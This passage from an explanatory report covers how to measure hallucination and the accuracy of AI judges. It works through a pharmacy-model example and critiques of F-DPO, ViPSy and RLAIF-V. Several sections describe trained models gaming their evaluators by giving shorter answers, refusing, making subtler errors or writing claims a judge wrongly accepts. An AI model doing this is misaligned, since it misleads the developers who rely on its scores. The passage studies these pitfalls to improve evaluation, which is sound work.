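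Showing people the AI judge's verdict before they give their own would distort any measurement of the judge's errors. The published accuracies imply that participants without help agreed with the AI on about 58 percent of the 280 sentences, and that agreement rose to about 74 percent when the AI's reasoning and verdict were shown. Participants' accuracy rose only from 67.3 to 69.8 percent, which is not a significant change. A developer who saw only the agreement figures would think the judge had improved by 16 points, although its verdicts were the same. If the developer used these human labels in ABC-Align or PP-SSL, the correction for the judge's errors would be too small, because people had copied many of those errors.

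Showing participants two AI arguments for opposite verdicts avoided over-reliance, but they did no better than without help, perhaps because they had so much to read. Only search results with selected quotations raised accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. For a developer who wants human labels to correct a judge, this suggests letting raters use the judge's sources while hiding its conclusions. The choice of quotations could still steer raters, so a sample of labels from people who saw no AI output would be a useful check.

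The reference labels in this study are stronger than those used to test ABC-Align and Debiased DPO, because they come from people with relevant training who belonged to neither source being tested. The labels could still be wrong where reliable evidence is hard to find online, since the raters, the participants and the AI would all struggle with the same sentences. The researchers measured only the quality of the labels and did not train a language model on the combined verdicts, so their results do not show whether better labels would have made Gemini more accurate.

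### From a better reward model to a better language model

The Skywork experiments similarly did not use their reward model to train a language model. In 2024, Chen, Zhu and colleagues reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that language models trained with moderately accurate reward models could outperform those trained with the most accurate ones. Their models were small and are now old, but Razin and colleagues' later work on reward variance and the results of *RewardBench 2* support the general point.

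Accuracy can also miss the errors that matter most in training, because it counts every test pair equally, while training favors the answers with the highest scores. Suppose 1 percent of the medicines model's answers cite an invented clinical trial, and the reward model wrongly scores these above all others. Only about 2 percent of randomly chosen pairs contain such an answer, so this fault lowers accuracy by at most two points. But if the developer samples 64 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one cites an invented trial, in which case the developer will keep such an answer. Reinforcement learning would worsen the problem by making these answers more common.

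A weighting could therefore raise a reward model's accuracy by seven points, as ABC-Align did in its hardest Skywork test, without fixing a fault like this, while another could fix it and gain only two points.

DPO has no separate reward model, but Frankel and colleagues' measure for it has a similar weakness. They count a test pair as correct if the ratio of the trained model's probability to the starting model's is higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. If training halves the preferred answer's probability and divides the rejected answer's by ten, the pair counts as correct, although the model is now less likely to write either. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which may be worse than both. The 72 percent result on UltraFeedback is therefore weak evidence about the quality of what the model writes.

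The GSM8K experiment and the Debiased DPO experiments scored the trained models' own output, using an answer check, a sentiment classifier and gpt-4o-mini. The corresponding test for the medicines model would be to train a separate language model with each weighting and have pharmacists compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote each answer.

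## Why are claims of reduced hallucination hard to check?

Developers often claim that a training method makes a model hallucinate less. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact even though it is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. To show that the medicines model hallucinates less after training, its developer has to decide how to count hallucinations and then find a judge who recognises them equally well in the old and new answers.

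### Counting hallucinations

Suppose the old and new versions of the model each answer the same 100 questions, and pharmacists check every claim:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 1,000 | 500 |
| False claims | 60 | 40 |
| Answers with at least one false claim | 20 | 25 |
| False claims per answer | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of claims that are false | 6% | 8% |
| Share of answers with a false claim | 20% | 25% |

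Depending on the measure, the developer could report that hallucination fell by a third, rose by a third, or rose by a quarter. The share of answers with a false claim is probably the most useful figure for a patient who reads one answer and acts on it. An editor who has to correct every mistake would care more about the number of false claims per answer. In all three measures, a wrong date counts as much as a wrong dose.

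The result also depends on whether the developer counts false claims or unsupported ones. Suppose the model has to answer from a patient leaflet on simvastatin. If the model warns that grapefruit juice can raise the level of the drug in the blood, and the leaflet doesn't mention this, the warning is true but unsupported. If the leaflet is out of date and the model repeats an old dose limit from it, the claim is supported but false. Training the model to stick to the leaflet would reduce unsupported claims but could increase false ones.

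### Shorter answers and refusals

A model can lower some of these figures by making fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 3 percent chance of being false, 26 percent of ten-claim answers will contain a false claim, but only 14 percent of five-claim answers will, even though the individual claims are equally reliable. A model can also lower the share of its claims that are false by adding obvious truths.

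Training can accidentally reward short answers. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models that answer questions about images. Their method splits each candidate answer into separate claims, has a model check each claim, and prefers the answer with fewer rejected claims. A short answer has fewer claims to reject, so they dropped pairs whose preferred answer was too short, until the average lengths of the preferred and non-preferred answers differed by less than one word. They also tried ranking answers by the share of rejected claims, but ranking by the number gave better results.

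Refusals cause a similar problem. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and after training it declines to answer 30 of them, including 10 it would have got wrong. Wrong answers now make up 10 percent of all questions, or 14 percent of those it answers. If refusals count as errors, the error rate is 40 percent. Correct answers have fallen from 80 to 60.

Researchers score refusals in opposite ways. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate hallucination detectors, counts every refusal as a hallucination. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to score answers for factuality from 0 to 10. In one example, a user asks for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. An answer that complied scored 1, and a refusal scored 9. The explanation GPT-4o-mini gave for the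 low score was mainly that the answer promoted illegal and unethical actions. A model that learned to refuse such requests would therefore appear to hallucinate less.

### Better liked but less correct

People's preferences don't measure hallucination either. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe an early case in which preference rose while correctness fell. They trained a model on preferences supplied by ChatGPT, then had people compare its answers to 240 prompts with the original model's, without knowing which model had written which answer. The trained model won 58 percent of the comparisons. But the raters also judged whether each answer was satisfactory, based on honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness, and the satisfactory share fell from 62.9 percent for the original model to 58.3 percent for the trained one.

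Li and colleagues reviewed individual cases and found that the trained model mostly won by improving the style of answers that were already satisfactory. It also wrote in more detail, which led to more mistakes. For example, when a user asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the starting model gave only that line. The trained model gave the line, much more of the poem, and an inaccurate explanation of the poem.

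ChatGPT's labels help explain this. Human checkers found that only 48 percent of its labels were right on multiple-choice pairs and 56 percent on mathematics pairs, so the reward model could learn little about correctness from them. Li and colleagues then gave ChatGPT the known answers to these questions, and its accuracy rose to 82 and 80 percent. A model trained on the improved labels and some extra safety data won 57 percent of comparisons, and 65 percent of its answers were satisfactory.

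The fall from 62.9 to 58.3 percent amounts to 11 answers, so chance could explain it. The decline is more convincing because satisfaction fell steadily, from 62.5 percent early in training to 54.6 percent at the end, and the model's average score on four standard benchmarks dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 by the 360th training step. Today's judges are far better than the ChatGPT of that time, but a developer who measures only preference could still miss a decline like this.

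### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Experts rarely have time to read every answer, so developers usually have an AI judge count the hallucinations. The rate it reports depends on its sensitivity (Se), here the share of hallucinated answers that it flags, and its specificity (Sp), the share of sound answers that it passes:

measured rate = Se × true rate + (1 − Sp) × (1 − true rate)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen showed how to invert this formula for disease screening, to recover the true rate from the measured one:

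true rate = (measured rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, and 20 percent of the medicines model's answers contain a hallucination. In 1,000 answers, the judge flags 160 of the 200 hallucinated ones and 40 of the 800 sound ones. The measured hallucination rate is 20 percent, which is correct only because the 40 false alarms offset the 40 missed hallucinations.

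After training, the judge reports a hallucination rate of 14 percent. The inverted formula gives a true rate of (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75, or 12 percent. If the judge's error rates have stayed the same, the judge has understated the improvement, since the true rate fell by eight percentage points and the reported rate fell by only six.

But the new model's hallucinations may be harder to spot. If the judge's sensitivity has dropped to 0.5 and the true rate is still 20 percent, the judge will report 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, which is also 14 percent. In 1,000 new answers, the two cases look like this:

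| | True rate 12%, sensitivity 0.8 | True rate 20%, sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers flagged | 96 | 100 |
| Sound answers flagged | 44 | 40 |
| Hallucinated answers passed | 24 | 100 |
| Sound answers passed | 836 | 760 |

Telling these cases apart requires expert labels on the new model's answers, because labels on the old answers would give a sensitivity of 0.8 in both. The labels must include answers that the judge passed. A developer who asked pharmacists to review only the 140 flagged answers would miss the difference, because about 70 percent of those are hallucinated in either case. Of the 860 passed answers, 2.8 percent are hallucinated in one case and 11.6 percent in the other. A random sample of 200 passed answers would contain about 6 hallucinated ones if the overall rate had fallen to 12 percent, and about 23 if it had not fallen.

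Sensitivity is likely to drop when the developer trains the model on the judge's labels, because that training discourages only the errors the judge detects. Suppose the model stops making some of those errors but keeps all 40 the judge missed. If the judge then flags 14 percent of answers, the true rate will be 13.7 percent, so the corrected figure of 12 percent will be slightly too low. If training removes every error the judge detects, the judge will still flag 4.8 percent of answers, all false alarms. The formula will then give a rate just below zero, although 4 percent of answers are still hallucinated.

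The true rate would stay at 20 percent only if the model replaced obvious errors with subtle ones. For instance, it might stop inventing drug names and start giving slightly wrong doses.

The reported rate can also fall because the judge wrongly flags fewer sound answers. If the new model's writing style eliminated these errors, the reported rate would drop from 20 to 16 percent even if the model hallucinated just as often.

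Even if the judge's error rates are stable, the developer has to estimate them. A random sample of 200 old answers would contain only about 40 hallucinated ones, so an estimated sensitivity of 0.8 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. From that uncertainty alone, the corrected rate of 12 percent could be anywhere from about 10 to 14 percent.

### Checking automatic measures against people

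Many studies of hallucination have judged answers with ROUGE-L, a cruder method than using a language model. ROUGE-L was originally designed for summaries and compares the wording of an answer with that of a reference answer. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order and calculates what share of each text this series makes up. The score is the harmonic mean of the two shares, and researchers commonly treat an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3.

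Word-overlap F1 penalises correct answers for being longer than the reference. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination because only one of its six words matches.

*The Illusion of Progress* tested ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini against human labels. Three people labelled 200 answers that a small open-weight model, Mistral 7B, had given to questions from Google searches. The published results fit a sample in which people judged 70 answers wrong and 130 right:

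| | Wrong answers flagged (of 70) | Right answers flagged (of 130) | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 67 | 100 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 24 | 0.72 |

ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini both caught nearly all the wrong answers, but ROUGE-L also flagged most of the right ones. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two measures disagreed, so both probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers. Still, if GPT-4o-mini always flagged 24 of every 130 right answers, it would report a hallucination rate of 18 percent for a model that made no mistakes.

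The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to re-examine several hallucination detectors that others had evaluated with ROUGE-L. One detector flags answers containing words to which the model had assigned low probabilities. They measured each detector by the chance that it gives a hallucinated answer a higher score than a sound one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Mistral's answers to the Google questions, this detector scored 0.85 when they used ROUGE-L to identify hallucinations, but 0.58 when they used GPT-4o-mini. The paper reports a 45.9 percent drop, but that figure is the difference divided by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives a drop of 31 percent, which is still large.

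Simple statistics about answer length matched or outperformed some sophisticated detectors. Length affects ROUGE-L directly, as the Canberra example shows, so a detector can score well by picking out long answers. For the same reason, a training method could reduce a hallucination rate based on ROUGE-L just by teaching a model to give shorter answers.

### The evidence behind three recent claims

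Three methods that train models on AI labels show the kinds of evidence behind claims of reduced hallucination: F-DPO, by Chaduvula and colleagues; ViPSy, by Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*; and RLAIF-V. None uses an adaptive weighting, but a claim that an adaptive weighting reduces hallucination would need the same kinds of evidence.

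| | Who labelled the training data | Who or what scored the results | Same model in both roles? | New answers checked by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-DPO | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini; reference answers on one benchmark | Yes | A subset of unstated size |
| ViPSy | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Programs using human annotations of images | No | None in the reported benchmarks |
| RLAIF-V, 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | Programs, GPT-4 and people | No | 146 per model |
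| RLAIF-V, 12B | The model being trained | Programs, GPT-4 and people | No | 146 per model |

**F-DPO** starts from preference pairs in Skywork, the collection of human and machine preferences that Frankel and colleagues also used. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them, which gives GPT-4o-mini's labels full weight whenever they conflict with the original preference. Training then gives extra weight to pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer. Some of the hallucinated answers were made by having a language model insert two or three errors into a correct answer.

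GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers to held-out prompts, and any answer with a factuality score below 5 counted as hallucinated. The hallucination rate fell most for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, from 42.4 percent to 8.4 percent, while ordinary DPO reduced it to 30.2 percent. The rate also fell for five of the other six models, but it rose from 9.8 to 11.6 percent for Gemma-2-2B.

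An error that GPT-4o-mini can't recognise would pass as factual in both the training data and the test. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge this risk. For the training data, they prompted GPT-4o-mini to be an "extremely strict" judge and to count vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers as hallucinated, while for the test they prompted it to be lenient. Using different prompts changes the standard that GPT-4o-mini applies but doesn't add the knowledge it would need to recognise such an error.

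They also report a correlation of 0.8 between GPT-4o-mini's scores and human annotations, but not the number of answers it is based on. A single correlation cannot show whether the judge became less sensitive after training. In the medicines example, with 1,000 answers from each version labelled by experts, the correlation between the experts' verdicts and the judge's would be 0.73 if the hallucination rate had fallen to 12 percent and 0.64 if it had not fallen. A small sample could easily fail to distinguish these two correlations. Chaduvula and colleagues would need to report the judge's missed errors and false alarms separately for the trained and untrained models.

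The improvement also depends on the prompts. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 1.7 percent before training to 3.0 percent after it, a difference of about ten answers that could be chance. Before training, its rate on the held-out prompts was much higher, at 42.4 percent. GPT-4o-mini also rated 49 percent of the untrained model's answers to those prompts as unhelpful, compared with 4 percent on AlpacaEval. Something other than false claims, such as incomplete answers, may therefore have lowered its factuality scores on the held-out prompts, and part of the large drop in its hallucination rate there may come from fixing that.

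The best evidence for F-DPO comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that often lead models to repeat common misconceptions. On 500 of these questions, Qwen2.5-14B chose the true answer from a list 58.5 percent of the time after F-DPO, compared with 50 percent before training and 47.2 percent after ordinary DPO. GPT-4o-mini doesn't judge the model's answers in this test. However, the test measures which listed answer a model assigns the highest probability, and a model that does this well can still make things up when it writes freely.

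**ViPSy** trains models to describe images. The model writes several captions for an image, and an image generator turns each caption into a new picture. A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, lists the objects that the original shares with the generated pictures. Guided by this list, the model writes eight new descriptions, and the judge picks the most and least accurate to form a training pair.

To score the trained models' descriptions, Nam and Jeong mainly used programs that compare the objects a description names with the objects that people had marked in the image. On a benchmark called Object HalBench, they report two rates:

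- response rate = descriptions that name at least one absent object / all descriptions
- mention rate = mentions of absent objects / all mentions of objects

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model that many such studies use, the response rate fell from 51.3 to 4.0 percent and the mention rate from 25.9 to 2.6 percent. People had marked the objects in advance, so the judge's mistakes don't carry over into these scores, which is an advantage over F-DPO's main test.

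But the programs check only a narrow kind of error. In one of Nam and Jeong's examples, a description puts a bicycle on the wrong side of the scene and adds a nonexistent second one. Neither mistake would affect these rates, because the image does contain a bicycle. The rates also don't reflect how much a description leaves out, so "There is a dog" would get a perfect score for any picture with a dog. The trained model improved on separate tests of visual understanding, which suggests that it didn't just learn to say less, but those tests don't measure how complete its descriptions are.

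Nam and Jeong also report that the response rate, the share of descriptions that are faulty, was 24.5 percent lower than with the best previous method, at 4.0 percent instead of 5.3. The published percentages fit a test of 300 descriptions, which would mean 12 faulty descriptions instead of 16, and that difference could easily be chance. The gain on AMBER, a benchmark with 1,004 images, is more secure. On that benchmark, 9.6 percent of descriptions named an absent object, compared with 13.6 percent for the previous method.

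**RLAIF-V** is the only one of the three with a substantial human check, and its results show how much the measure matters. For the 7B version, Yu and colleagues report these rates of answers with a hallucination:

| Measure | Before training | After training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, scored by a program | 54.5% | 10.5% | 81% |
| MMHal-Bench, scored by GPT-4 | 63.5% | 32.3% | 49% |
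| 146 answers, scored by people | 67.1% | 44.5% | 34% |

Human evaluators still found a hallucination in nearly half the answers. The rate fell by 22.6 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so the improvement is real but its size is uncertain.

The 146 prompts come from the same two benchmarks, 50 from Object HalBench and 96 from MMHal-Bench, so the automatic scores can be estimated for the same mix. They come to about 60 percent before training and 25 percent after it, while people found 67 and 45 percent. The gap therefore grew from about 7 points to about 20, as it would if the remaining errors had become harder for the automatic measures to detect. This is weak evidence, because the 50 prompts may not be typical of Object HalBench and the human figures are imprecise. For the 12B version, which learned from its own verdicts, the same calculation shows the gap shrinking from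 about 22 points to 13.

Results on other benchmarks conflict on whether RLAIF-V helped. Yu and colleagues report that it raised the 7B model's accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions from 73.5 to 76.8 percent. But when Nam and Jeong tested RLAIF-V on HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions about charts, maps and optical illusions, it scored 35.1 percent, compared with 46.8 percent for the model without that training. A score so far below half may mean that the model heavily favoured one answer, or that it often failed to give a clear yes or no. A developer who checked only the objects in the model's descriptions would miss either problem.

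### Checking against a source

A developer could reply that checks can be much more reliable when every answer has to be based on a known source. A judge can decide whether a leaflet supports a claim by comparing the two texts, without knowing any pharmacology.

Yu and colleagues provide some evidence for this. In their benchmark, GPT-4 judges answers about images using a written description of each image, 706 words on average. GPT-4V, which could see images, drafted the descriptions, and people corrected and extended them over at least three rounds. When GPT-4 used these descriptions to compare pairs of answers, a human annotator agreed with 96 of 100 verdicts, compared with 85 of 100 on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 has less information about each image. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but some of it may arise because the benchmarks ask different questions. The annotator saw GPT-4's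 verdict before agreeing or disagreeing, which may have raised both figures, since people in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study often followed an AI verdict even when it was wrong.

Narrow questions help too. People accepted 96.7 percent of the preference pairs that RLAIF-V's labelling model produced when it checked answers one claim at a time, compared with 66.7 percent when it gave each answer a single overall score.

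The medicines developer could use both ideas by splitting each answer into claims and having the judge check whether the official leaflet supports each one. Pharmacists could then check the judge faster, because they would only have to find the relevant passage. They would still need to check new answers after training, since a model can learn to write claims that the judge wrongly accepts because they resemble the leaflet. For example, a claim might give the right dose but leave out that the dose applies only to adults.

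This kind of check also covers only what the source covers. If the leaflet doesn't mention a drug interaction, an answer that leaves out the warning will pass. Patients ask many questions that no leaflet settles, such as whether to stop taking a medicine that makes them tired.
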